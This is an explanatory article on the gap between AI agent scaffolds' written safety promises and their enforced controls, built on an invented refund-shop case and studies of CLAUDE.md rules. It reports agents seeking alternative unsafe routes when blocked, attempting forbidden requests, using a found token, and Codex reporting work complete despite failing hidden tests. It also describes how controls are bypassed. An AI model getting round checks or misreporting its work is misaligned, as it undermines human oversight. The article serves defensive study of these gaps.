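# Gaps between the documented safety properties of agent scaffolds and their code

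## What an agent scaffold is and what its documents promise

A large language model takes in text and produces text. To send an email, edit a file or pay a refund, it depends on an agent scaffold, the ordinary software around it that provides tools, carries out the model's tool calls and applies limits. Many writers call this software a harness, which *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines as everything in an agent except the model. That paper examines the source code of eleven scaffolds for coding agents, meaning agents that read, write and run code in a software project. Some authors use "scaffold" for the material a developer assembles before a run, such as the prompt and the tool list, and "harness" for the program that then runs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops the distinction because, in practice, the running program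 keeps rebuilding that material.

Scaffolds come with a design specification that sets out what the system must do, a manual that explains its settings, and a description of each tool. Coding agents also read instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in which developers leave them guidance. Any of these documents may state that some harmful event will not happen, for instance that an action a person has rejected does not run. Such a statement is a documented safety property, and there is an enforcement gap where the running code does not guarantee it. A control's name can raise the same expectation without any specification. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of approval and cancellation controls, starts from an operator who clicks "reject" and assumes that the action did not occur. A control's implied contract is what users reasonably expect from its name and manual.

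When a coding agent has written both the specification and the code, the person in charge may have read only the specification. If the code doesn't match it, that person may be wrong about the system's limits.

### One turn of the loop

Consider an invented case. An online shop runs an agent that answers customers who want their money back. The shop, its code and all its numbers are made up. The agent's specification makes five promises:

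1. A refund above $200 waits for a person's approval.
2. Card numbers never appear in the logs.
3. The agent can read orders but cannot change them.
4. A run stops after 50 steps.
5. The log records every action.

A customer writes that a $640 coffee machine arrived broken. The scaffold sends the model the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), the list of tools and the customer's message. The model replies with structured text that names a tool, `refund_order`, and gives an order number and an amount, but this reply does not itself move any money. The scaffold checks the reply and, because the amount is above $200, pauses until a member of staff accepts or rejects the refund. This pause is called an approval gate. If the refund is accepted, the scaffold calls the payment service, adds the result to the conversation and sends the updated conversation to the model for its next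 turn. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool or when the loop reaches a limit.

Real scaffolds work in much the same way. *Agentao* (2026) describes one of them and identifies the separation between choosing a tool and executing it as the key property of the loop. Every check in the scaffold's code runs between those two steps. The scaffold in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has three checks there for any action on a project's files. It rejects file paths that lead outside the project, blocks edits to files that the agent has not read in the current session, and sorts each action into allow, ask or deny. If a tool fails, the scaffold returns the error to the model as text so the model can try something else.

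Barbaste and colleagues divide a scaffold into seven parts:

- the loop itself;
- the connection to the model;
- the tools;
- the memory, which settles how much of the earlier conversation the model still sees;
- the safety and permission checks;
- the machinery for starting sub-agents, which are further agents that take over a piece of the task;
- the extension points, where users add tools of their own, often through MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents over a shared protocol).

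The smallest system in the sample, Mini-SWE-Agent, covers all of this in roughly 100 lines of Python, and its safety part is little more than limits on steps, cost and time. OpenAI's Codex has about 1.1 million lines. A single sentence in a specification can depend on several parts. For example, the shop's step limit belongs to the loop, but it also has to hold when the sub-agent machinery starts another loop.

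### Where a promise can live

Teaching slides from UT Austin reduce agent permissions to two questions: "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" How reliably the answers are enforced depends on whether they are written in text that the model reads, coded into the scaffold, or imposed by the operating system.

The easiest way to add a safety rule to a scaffold is to write it in the text the model reads. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the design that mainstream scaffolds share, and lists safety and policy constraints as one module of the system prompt, alongside the agent's persona and tips on using tools. Text can carry rules that no program could check, such as "be fair to the customer", but it cannot guarantee that the model will follow them. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that Claude treats CLAUDE.md files as "context, not enforced configuration". According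 to the same page, long files reduce adherence, and Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions.

The scaffold's code carries out the actions the model chooses. Before a tool runs, according to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), the scaffold may check permissions, apply policy rules, validate the arguments or wait for a person. Claude Code usually relies on permission rules, which are settings that make the program allow, block or ask about an action. Anthropic states that nothing in a prompt or a CLAUDE.md file changes what the program allows. A stricter approach is to leave dangerous tools off the model's list. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) prefers this approach, arguing that a model that can see a tool can also argue for its use and probe the permission logic for edge cases. The argument is sound, but removing a tool prevents an action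 only if no remaining tool can perform it, and a general-purpose shell can perform most actions.

So the guarantee that scaffold code offers depends on two conditions. Every path to a side effect (a change outside the agent, such as a payment or a deleted file) must pass through the check, and the check must recognise the action. Security engineers call the first condition complete mediation.

Below the scaffold, the operating system can confine a program in a sandbox. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists file and network access, running other programs, and resource use among the things a sandbox constrains. These limits hold even when the model and the scaffold's own code both go wrong, as long as the action happens inside the sandbox. A database account without write permission gives similar protection, because the database server rejects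 any write made through that account.

Limits at this depth have very little information about what an action means, though. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) compare eight designs for placing a control around an agent, and point out that a control in the core of the operating system can detect file paths and network endpoints but not which tool or session an action belongs to. In the shop's case, a $20 refund and a $2,000 refund are the same connection to the same payment service, so the operating system cannot hold back only the large one.

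A sandbox may also cover less than its name suggests. Soldani's independent manual, *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), explains that Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start, while the built-in file tools follow permission rules instead and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says the most common mistake is believing that the sandbox restricts everything. Five of the eleven scaffolds in Barbaste and colleagues' study ship no sandbox at all. The security documentation for one of them, Pi, defends this on the grounds that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

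*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that operates a mirror-coating machine and has no safety logic of its own. The limits are outside the model, in the machine's control application, which applies the same interlocks to commands from the agent and from a human operator's panel. A recipe can pass every check and still produce a poor mirror, so the researchers judge the mirrors separately. The paper describes the safety mechanisms only as documented and as they read in the source code, and it does not claim that they would withstand a determined attempt to defeat them.

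### What the shop's code does

Someone who compared the shop's specification with its code would find that only one of the five promises holds as written.

| Promise | What the code does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval above $200 | `refund_order` asks a person; a second tool, `refund_items`, does not | Covers only some paths |
| No card numbers in logs | One sentence in the system prompt | No control exists |
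| Read-only access to orders | The database account has no permission to write | Holds |
| At most 50 steps | Each sub-agent starts its own counter at zero | Covers only some paths |
| A log of every action | The program ignores logging errors and carries on | Lets actions through when it fails |

The card rule has no control behind it. The scaffold writes the logs, so if it logs a customer's chat message before passing it to the model, any card number in the message is logged even if the model obeys the rule perfectly. The model may obey for months, and from outside the promise will look kept.

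Suppose a developer notices this, writes a filter that blanks out card numbers, and tests it thoroughly, but forgets to attach it to the logger. Now *a control exists but is not connected*. This version is harder to spot, because a reviewer who searches the code for the filter will find it, and its tests pass. Claude Code's permission rules are a mild real example. According to Anthropic's documentation in October 2026, a rule matches nothing if it uses a tool's on-screen label and that label differs from the tool's internal name, though the program prints a warning at startup if the rule is meant to block or ask. Soldani had to correct a worse case in the first edition of the handbook. According to the book's list of errors, its model policy for companies "did not do what it said", because it gave one setting a value that the setting does not accept.

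The approval gate works but *covers only some paths*. The shop's developers later added `refund_items` for partial refunds, and that tool calls the payment service directly. The step limit fails similarly. A run that starts three sub-agents can reach 200 steps, 50 in the main loop and 50 in each sub-agent, without any counter passing its limit. A control's partial coverage is often known. Anthropic describes a rule against a shell command as covering the form that Claude usually writes, and adds that it "isn't a security boundary around the program".

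Whether a restarted counter is a fault depends on what the documentation promises. Claude Code counts how often it has refused permission in a session, and after a certain number of refusals it goes back to asking the user. Barbaste and colleagues found that background sub-agents each start their own count, by design, so that refusals in one do not affect another. This design is reasonable, but it would be an enforcement gap if the manual said that the count covers the whole session.

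When the log fails, actions still go through. If the disk is full, the refund goes out and leaves no record. Developers often choose this on purpose so that a full disk doesn't stop a shop from paying refunds, but "a log of every action" means that no refund should go out unrecorded. Claude Code's sandbox had the same default in May 2026. According to Anthropic, if the sandbox could not start, the program showed a warning and ran commands without it, unless an administrator had changed a setting to make this a hard failure. Codex does the opposite with its automatic approval reviewer, a model that assesses risky commands. Barbaste and colleagues report that Codex treats a timeout or a garbled verdict from the reviewer as a refusal.

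Read-only access is the promise that holds, but it could lapse. If the shop later gives the database account permission to write, so that the agent can correct delivery addresses, the document will be out of date even though its wording hasn't changed. The sensible fix may then be to update the specification, not the code. Products under rapid development often produce this gap. Soldani records that release 2.1.283 of Claude Code made "auto mode", in which a classifier model reviews actions in place of the user, the default starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Earlier releases had made it the default on only some plans. An office guide that promised staff a prompt before each edit could have become false with that release. Soldani also counts 41 pages added to Claude Code's official documentation and 29 removed between late August and mid-November 2026.

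### What to count

Four of the five rules for the shop's agent have some gap in enforcement, but only one has no control at all. A survey that counted "unenforced" rules would need to specify whether the term covers rules with any gap or only those with no control.

Counting by tool gives a milder result. Suppose the agent has six tools, two of which can pay out money, and one of those two lacks a check it needs. The share of tools missing a needed check is one in six, or one in two if the harmless tools are left out.

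A survey can also count faults by framework, the shared library on which many companies build their agents. If the restarted step counter comes from a framework that 300 companies use, a survey of frameworks counts one fault and a survey of deployed agents counts 300. Framework surveys also tend to score a framework as failing if any one of its guarantees fails, so the failure rate rises as researchers test more guarantees.

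In a hypothetical month with 1,000 runs, the agent pays a refund above $200 in 30 runs. In 6 of those 30, it uses `refund_items`, so nobody approves the payment. The failure rate is 0.6 percent of all runs, or 20 percent of the runs to which the promise applied. Both rates describe the same code, and the first is lower mostly because customers rarely return expensive goods.

Toyoda and colleagues count by path, and their results show how much a figure can depend on what is counted, even within one study. They list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can reach its effect. By their analysis, a scaffold's own permission checks cover 5 of the 15, and a control in the core of the operating system could cover 13. When they ran an actual operating-system control of this kind against 15 test actions, it checked 7 and missed 8, mostly because the product did not monitor the channels that tool calls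 use. The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the share of actions checked can't be compared directly with the share of paths covered. "Checked" means only that the action reached the control, not that the control made the right decision.

Counting incidents gives the smallest number. The shop had one that month, when a manager noticed a $900 payment that nobody remembered approving. The other five unapproved refunds were probably fair, and no one complained. A few more payments went out while the log disk was full, so the shop can't check whether any of those also skipped approval.

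## Theory of which written guarantees a program can enforce

Whether a program can enforce a written guarantee depends partly on the guarantee's wording and partly on what information the program has. Computer scientists worked out most of this theory for operating systems and concurrent programs, decades before language models. Several papers from 2026 apply it to agents.

### Promises as sequences of events

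A run of the shop's agent is a sequence of events: a message arrives, the model requests a refund, someone accepts it, the payment service pays. A promise divides all possible sequences into allowed and forbidden ones, and the allowed set is called a property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a safety property as one where every violation happens at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards can repair it. Let P be the allowed set, σ a whole run and σᵢ its first i events. P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is some i such that every continuation of σᵢ is also outside P.

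The approval promise is a safety property, because a finite series of events can break it. If $640 leaves the shop at the seventh event and nobody has approved the refund by then, the promise is broken, and a manager's approval at the eighth event comes too late. "Every customer gets an answer" can't be broken this way, because the answer could still come after any number of events. Alpern and Schneider call this a liveness property, meaning that every unfinished run can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. They also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Refunds above $200 go out once a person approves them" combines the safety property that no payment happens before approval with the liveness property that a payment eventually follows approval.

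A rule can be a safety property in this sense regardless of how harmful the forbidden event is, so a ban on sending email on Tuesdays qualifies.

### What a monitor can stop

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considers mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it when the next step would break a rule, as firewalls and operating system access checks do. Schneider proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons. The monitor sees only the current run, so its decision can't depend on what the program might have done in other runs. It also can't allow a forbidden beginning in the hope that a later step will correct it, since the program might halt before that step. And if it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Together, these requirements define a safety property.

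The proof gives a method for building the monitor. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a state called "no file read" and moves to a second state when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for "send", so an attempt to send ends the program. A monitor for the shop's approval rule would keep a list of the refund requests staff have accepted, and would have no transition for a large payment whose request is not on the list.

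A monitor can't enforce every safety property, though. Suppose the shop promised to answer every customer within an hour. A violation would happen at a definite moment, but a monitor couldn't prevent it by stopping the agent, because the hour would still run out. Schneider makes this point about a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a resource, and notes that the same limit is enforceable if it is counted in program steps.

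*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts the result to gates that allow, block or replace an agent's tool calls before they take effect. Ray requires a gate to stop every violation and never interfere with a run that would have complied. Such a gate exists only for safety properties whose violations it can detect from its memory and the facts available to it. No such gate can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it can't reverse a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment would interfere with runs in which the confirmation would have come.

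A monitor that can hold an action back and release it later can enforce more guarantees. *Kairos* (2026) describes such a monitor for agents, which keeps effects in a staging area until it has validated them. Because effects are held, the monitor must also tell the agent when it refuses one, or the agent will carry on as if the effect had happened. In the shop example, the agent might tell a customer that a refund was on its way after the monitor had refused it.

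Rewording the shop's logging promise is enough to make it enforceable. "The log records every action" could mean that every action eventually gets an entry, which no stopping monitor can guarantee. "No action runs until its entry is on disk" is a safety property, and a few lines of code can enforce it by writing the entry first and refusing the action if the write fails. The drawbacks are that a full disk now stops refunds and that the log will contain some payments that were attempted and then failed.

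### Conditions for a working check

All of this assumes that the check works. Since 1972, security engineers have used the term "reference monitor" for a check that runs on every access, that the programs it controls can't alter, and that is small enough to analyse and test completely.

Complete mediation requires a check to run on every access, a requirement that the shop's second refund tool violates. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) extends this requirement to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and adds that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. An approval gate must therefore distinguish a staff member's acceptance from a customer's message that mentions one. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) builds this identification into its rules, which can depend on which model call produced a message and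 which approvals led to an action.

Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why missing checks survive for so long. Normal use rarely tries an improper path, so finding an open one requires inspecting the code line by line, which is why they argue for keeping the mechanism small. Agents make an open path more likely to matter, because they look for another way when something blocks them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that in tests of safety enforcement, models took alternative unsafe paths after the direct violation had failed.

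A check also has to recognise the action it governs. Schneider's rule about sending works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Lists of forbidden shell commands are bad at this. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews ShellSieve, a project that tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found 69.0 to 98.6 percent of them fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended listing what is allowed instead, because people soon complain when a mistake in the list blocks something legitimate but may not notice when a list of prohibitions lets through something it should have blocked.

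Tamper resistance matters in practice for agents that edit files. If the shop kept its step counter in a file the agent could write to, the limit would depend on the agent leaving that file alone.

Finally, the program must run exactly the action it checked. Suppose a staff member approves a $640 refund, and the code looks up the amount again when it pays. If the order has changed since the approval, the shop pays an amount that nobody approved, even though the gate worked. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Rashidi sees the same pattern in a flaw, since patched by Anthropic, that let versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the trust dialog. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered checks also applies to an approval that lasts for a whole session, because the authority behind it may change.

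None of these conditions concerns how well the model behaves. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that its monitor keeps a run within the contract whatever actions the model proposes. The proof assumes only that the monitor intercepts every effect and translates it correctly into the events the contract mentions. Someone still has to make those assumptions true in each installation, as with machine-checked proofs about scaffolds. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which defines checks for high-risk actions, states that complete mediation, a protected verifier and the absence of other execution paths "remain deployment assumptions".

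The shop's five promises differ in whether a monitor could enforce them and in what the check would need to know.

| Promise | Can a stopping monitor enforce it? | What the check needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Approval above $200 | Yes | The amount and who accepted it |
| No card numbers in logs | Only as well as it can recognise a card number | The text of each log entry |
| Read-only access to orders | Yes | Which account is writing |
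| At most 50 steps | Yes | The total across all loops |
| A log of every action | Only if the entry must come first | Whether the entry is on disk |

### Why the card rule is harder

Suppose a customer's message to the shop's agent contains a card number in one run and a parcel number in another, and the scaffold logs both messages with the same command, `write_log`. Any rule that checks only command names gets the same input in both runs, so it must either block both log entries or allow both.

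So the check has to read the text. Ray discusses a similar promise, a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. A gate can enforce a daily limit on transfers by adding up amounts, but deciding whether an email contains personal data needs a judge that will sometimes be wrong. Card numbers are easier to detect than personal data in general, because they have a fairly fixed length and end in a check digit that a filter can verify. The filter would still flag about one in ten parcel numbers of the right length, and it would miss a card number that a customer spelled out in words or sent as a photograph.

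A stricter filter misses fewer card numbers but blocks more harmless entries. Ray proves that, for a single decision whose circumstances don't depend on the filter, the available information determines the best possible trade-off between these two errors. More judges reading the same text can't improve on that trade-off.

A program might be able to enforce some written guarantees by tracking where text came from. *Tether* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks information across steps for agents that work in a terminal. It argues that a monitor needs this tracking to stop the upload of a secret that has passed through temporary files, and that earlier monitors assumed structured calls with known meanings and explicit targets. A shop could likewise label whatever a customer types and track the label. But once the model has read a labelled message, anything it writes might contain information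 from that message, so the labels spread quickly.

No monitor could enforce exactly the stronger promise that nobody can learn anything about a card number from the logs. Schneider explains that whether information flows in one run depends partly on what other runs would have produced, and a monitor observes only one run. Monitors that prevent such flows enforce a stricter rule, which also forbids some harmless runs. The shop could also use a stricter rule for its own promise, logging only the tool's name, a valid order number and the amount, and no free text. This is easy to enforce, but staff would no longer have the customer's words when looking into a dispute.

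### When the code matches the specification

A program can do exactly what its specification requires and still let the harmful event happen. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson analysed this problem in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). In Zave's summary, the environment is "the only thing" that matters for requirements. In *The meaning of requirements* (1997), Jackson calls a requirement a condition on the world outside the machine. He describes a specification as a restricted kind of requirement that a programmer can implement without knowing anything more about that world.

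What connects them is the satisfaction argument. The code must meet the specification, and the specification together with assumptions about the world must logically entail the requirement:

specification + assumptions ⊢ requirement

University course slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call this test the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

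Suppose the shop's owner requires that no customer gets back more than $200 unless a member of staff has agreed. The specification says that the scaffold pauses every refund call above 200 until someone clicks "accept". The argument also assumes that all amounts are in dollars and that staff read a request before they accept it. It can then break down in three ways:

- **Wrong code.** The tool `refund_items` pays without pausing, although the specification says "every refund call".
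- **Wrong specification.** A customer returns three items at $150 each. Each call is below the limit, so the code correctly lets all three through, and $450 goes out without approval. The specification should have limited the running total, which a gate can also enforce.
- **False assumption.** The shop starts selling in Britain, and a refund of £190, worth more than $200, passes as 190. Nobody has touched the code or the specification.

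Comparing the specification with the code can reveal only the first of these faults. Rashidi reports a similar gap in research on enforcement, where every mechanism in a review of 39 papers assumes that the policy's author is honest and leaves mistakes in the policy unaddressed. The comparison is weakest when a coding agent wrote both the specification and the code. If the agent reinterpreted the owner's requirement before writing either, the two will agree but both be wrong.

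### Statements of intent

A developer might object that many of these "gaps" are misreadings, because a specification describes what people want, not what exists. Requirements engineering supports this objection. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a list of definitions from Zave and Jackson's article, separates indicative statements, which describe the world as it is regardless of the machine, from optative ones, which describe the world as people would like the machine to make it. Requirements and specifications are both optative. In a specification that predates the code, "Card numbers never appear in the logs" is an instruction to whoever builds the logger.

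The objection holds for drafts, roadmaps and design goals that readers can recognize as such. It also holds for most rules in instruction files, which are written for the model. And sometimes a document refers to a safeguard outside the program. Saltzer and Schroeder accept that "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" can provide part of the protection. If the shop's document said that staff delete card numbers from the logs every evening, a missing filter would not contradict it.

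The objection that a written guarantee is only a design goal fails once people rely on the guarantee as a description. Its grammar doesn't reliably show when that happens, since specifications routinely state goals in the present tense. A better test is how readers act on it. An owner who reads that large refunds wait for approval will probably stop checking the payments each morning. If the shop gave the owner the specification as a description of the live system, the promise about refunds is false, even if its author wrote it as a plan. The objection is even weaker for a "reject" button, because nobody who clicks it takes the label for a design goal.

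Even where the objection succeeds, it answers only the charge that the document is misleading, and the card numbers are still in the logs. A survey that treats every "never" in an instruction file as a guarantee will therefore overstate the number of false guarantees, but its count of rules that no control enforces may still be accurate.

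## Security rules in instruction files compared with available controls

Developers often write their safety rules for a coding agent as single sentences in an instruction file. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, found security content in 14.8 percent of 2,303 such files. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, sorted the sections of 3,387 files by topic and found a section on security or secrets in 36.3 percent of the AGENTS.md files and 29.9 percent of the CLAUDE.md files. Some of the difference may be because developers have added security rules over time, since the edit histories in the later study contain 116 added security headings and 18 removed. But the two studies chose their projects and classified the text differently, so the size of any increase is uncertain.

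These surveys count rules but do not assess whether any control could enforce them. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, assessed this for Claude Code by comparing the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files with the controls that Anthropic documents.

### Counting the matches

On 14 August 2026, Yan searched GitHub for files named CLAUDE.md. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, ranked by relevance. Yan examined 647 projects and excluded copies, very short files and files not mainly in English, which left 481 files, each from a different project. A program then split the files into lines and sentences and kept the 4,661 segments that contained words or phrases such as "must", "never", "only" or "ask before".

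Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, classified each segment by whether breaking its rule could harm security or privacy and whether Claude Code already has a control that could enforce it. The model classified 870 segments as security rules and found a control for 144 of them (16.6 percent).

A control counted as a match only if it covered the whole rule, including the action, its target, any conditions and who must approve it. Controls that also blocked many harmless actions did not count. Permission rules and sandbox settings were eligible, but hooks, which are checks that a developer attaches to the agent's tool calls, were excluded because they need either added code or another model's judgement.

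Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 segments without seeing the model's answers. The model had classed 60 as unrelated to security, 60 as security rules without a control, and 60 as security rules with one. After the practitioners' disagreements were settled, only 35 percent of the model's matches were confirmed. Yan had prompted the model to count doubtful cases as matches, which probably explains some of the wrong ones. The model had also missed about a third of the security rules among the segments.

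After correction for both errors, the strict estimate is that 4.4 percent of the security rules, or about 50 of roughly 1,150, had a matching control (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.7 percent). Under a looser standard, a control matched if it could target the command, file path or web domain in the rule, even if it missed some of the conditions. One practitioner's labels under the looser standard gave 14.3 percent, close to the model's 16.6 percent. The result therefore depends more on the definition of a match than on sampling error.

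### What permission rules cannot express

Yan's examples show where the strict standard draws the line.

| Rule in a CLAUDE.md file | Match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "do not run rails credentials" | Yes | A permission rule can block this command |
| "commit and push only when asked" | Yes | A permission rule can make the program ask first |
| "never commit secrets or tokens" | No | No permission rule reads the contents of a commit |
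| "run npm publish only when cutting a release" | No | A permission rule cannot tell whether this is a release |
| "only LLM API calls leave the network" | No | A list of allowed domains does not express this limit on data |

The first rule names a specific command, so the program can look for it. The rule about secrets concerns the content of a commit, a saved set of changes to the code. A permission rule could block every commit, but that would also stop ordinary work. A team could add a scanner that searches commits for passwords and access keys, but like the shop's filter for card numbers, it would have to recognise the secret to block it.

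Some verdicts are debatable. Yan finds no matching control for the rule "never merge to main, only the user does that", although a prompt before every merge would come fairly close to what the developer wanted. Counting such cases as matches moves the estimate towards 16 percent.

A rule's wording does little to help a developer tell whether a control exists for it. The model found a control for 23 percent of the rules whose first rule word was "never", 19 percent of those with "do not" and 11 percent of those with "only", with wide margins of error. Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only channel" because developers get no sign of whether a control backs what they have written. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) similarly says that an instruction the agent misses may go unnoticed without extra tools.

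Not all of the remaining 95.6 percent of rules are failures of the scaffold. Several of Yan's examples, such as a ban on the `eval()` function, concern the code that the agent writes, not the actions it takes. Projects can enforce such rules with code review, automated tests or scanners, none of which Yan examined, so a rule without a match may still be well enforced outside the scaffold.

A rule that matches a built-in control may still have no protection. Yan checked only that the control exists, and did not check whether anyone had switched it on or whether it works. The share of rules with an active built-in control could therefore be well below 4.4 percent.

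To check how many rules the word search had missed, a practitioner read 50 of the files in full and found 95 security rules. The search had caught 63 of them, or 66.3 percent, with an interval of 48.8 to 82.0 percent. Many of the rules it missed were plain statements with no word like "must" or "never". Nobody knows whether the missed rules have matching controls at the same rate as the ones it caught. The 481 files are also not a random sample of public projects, because GitHub ranked the results by relevance. Most of the projects were obscure, and 58 percent had no stars, the marks GitHub users give to projects they like.

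Yan repeated the automated part of the study on 701 CLAUDE.md files from the *Agent READMEs* collection. The model found 773 security rules and a matching control for 25.1 percent of them, with an interval of 20.8 to 30.0 percent. No one checked these labels by hand, and the model may well have overcounted matches again. This result supports the claim that most rules lack a matching control, but it doesn't confirm the 4.4 percent figure.

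### How often agents follow written rules

A rule that no control enforces can still change what the model does. Yan cites a result from Rashidi's review in which removing one sentence about an agent's permitted scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0 to 17.1 percent. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) traced the steps agents took and found that they generally followed the rules in instruction files, but studies that score individual rules report more failures.

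Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, looked for evidence that agents followed instructions in 6,541 real commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. They had a language model write a checking script for each instruction, then ran the script on commits made while that instruction was in force. Agents followed the average instruction in 59.8 percent of the commits it applied to. They followed 54.4 percent of instructions every time and 37.3 percent never. Half of the instructions had three or fewer commits to judge by, but this split between always and never remained when the researchers kept only instructions with at least five.

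The scripts are a more serious weakness. When a researcher checked 94 of them by hand, only 71.3 percent correctly tested what the instruction required. A common fault was to accept only the example given in the instruction, such as a particular filename. Some of the 37.3 percent may therefore reflect faulty scripts rather than agents failing to follow instructions. Other scripts reported compliance when there was nothing to check, though the researchers tried to filter out these cases.

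Only 18 of the 2,053 instructions in these results were security rules. Their average was 58.6 percent, but 18 is too few to show whether agents take more care with security rules than with others. Commits also can't be used to check rules such as "ask before deleting production data", because asking leaves no trace in the code.

In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' whole runs to catch lapses of that kind. They turned the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects into 823 checks and ran four models on 500 tasks. The agents broke 43.1 percent of the policies that applied. They had the documentation's address and an instruction to consult it, but searched for the policies in only 28.9 percent of runs. Putting the policies in one local file raised compliance by 8.75 points on average, so most of the violations had some other cause.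 Most of these policies cover documentation, coding style and tests, so breaking one is usually harmless.

A high compliance score can overstate the effect of a written rule, since the agent might have behaved that way without it. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate a rule's effect from the models' default behavior, partly by running tasks without the rule. Across 12 models, compliance ranged from 72.1 to 85.9 percent for all rules, and from 66.1 to 78.6 percent for rules that went against the default. Agents broke prohibitions and upper limits about as often (20.8 percent of the time) as they failed to do something required (23.8 percent). These figures are uncertain because a language model helped to judge 86.8 percent of the results. When the researchers tried a different judge on a sample, the two judges agreed on only 62.1 percent of verdicts.

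The most direct test of security rules is small. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested three coding agents in October 2026 on tasks that contained temptations. In one task, a service refused the agent's request, but a forbidden older route would have completed the job. In another, a powerful access token was in a file that the task didn't need. The agents' own permission prompts were off, and a filter blocked forbidden requests. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 3 of 45 runs without a rules file and in 2 of 45 runs with a rules file.

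The numbers are too small to show whether the file helped. An error in Dhuri's script also left the filter on for both groups, so the results don't show how often the agents would have broken the security rules without it. The file may have had some effect, though. A token that one agent found in the project reached the service in all five runs without the file and in none of the five with it, although the filter blocked one attempt in the second group.

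Even a high rate of obedience may be too low for a safety rule. If an agent obeys a rule 99 times in 100 and each occasion is independent, it has about a 63 percent chance of breaking the rule at least once in 100 occasions. The all-or-nothing pattern in Voria and colleagues' results suggests that the occasions often aren't independent, and that an agent that ignores a rule once may well ignore it every time. A developer could find a rule that an agent always ignores by testing it a few times, but would probably miss a rare lapse that way.

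### Turning prose into checks

Developers can also write their own checks for rules that have no built-in control. The model classified 446 of Yan's 870 rules as enforceable with added code, but no person verified its classifications. Two tools from 2026 use language models to write such code from the text of the rules.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) starts with the instruction file's headings, because a rule's scope often depends on them. If "Use pytest" appears under "Backend" and "Testing", a model rewrites it as a rule about backend tests only. The tool then sorts the rules by what a check would need to inspect. For rules about commands, it puts a small program in front of the real one to check each command and block forbidden ones with an explanation. For rules about code, it searches the code's structure for the banned pattern. For rules that need judgement, such as a ban on using another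 component's stored settings, a model reviews the change and can only issue a warning.

On 300 tasks from 12 Python projects, agents using ContextCov finished with no detected violations in 88.3 percent of cases. The figure was 67.0 percent for agents that had only the instruction file and 50.3 percent for agents that received comments from a second model. The extra checks didn't lower the share of tasks solved, which was 57.3 percent with ContextCov and 53.0 percent with the file alone.

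The comparison favours ContextCov, though, because the study used ContextCov's own checks to identify violations, and only its agents had received feedback from them. If a check misstated a rule, an agent that passed the check still counted as compliant. The instruction files were also artificial, since a model had compiled them from the projects' existing documentation.

Sharma tested the translation separately by running the checks on the projects' existing code, where they reported 5,435 violations. People reviewed 384 of these reports and judged 82.81 percent to be real violations. This test could not measure how many real violations the checks missed.

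Some false alarms occur because ContextCov deliberately reads ambiguous rules strictly. The rule "Use pnpm", for example, makes it block three rival JavaScript package installers everywhere, even if the developer meant it for only one folder. Sharma argues that developers can correct a rule that blocks too much, whereas missed violations accumulate unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder gave much the same reason for listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden.

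A strict reading can also do harm that is less visible. In another part of Dhuri's study, the rules file required any request that might be repeated to carry a key that prevents duplicates. Codex applied this rule to requests for which the tasks hadn't asked for a key, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. Codex's own tests passed, and it reported the work as complete. The other three agents read the rule more narrowly, and their scores fell only slightly.

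*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) translates a narrower kind of text: rules about who may do what with which data, such as a rule that nurses may read prescriptions but not change them. A model identifies the person, action, resource and any conditions, then writes the rule in Rego, a language for access policies that a separate program enforces. The tool checks that the code compiles and generates tests for it.

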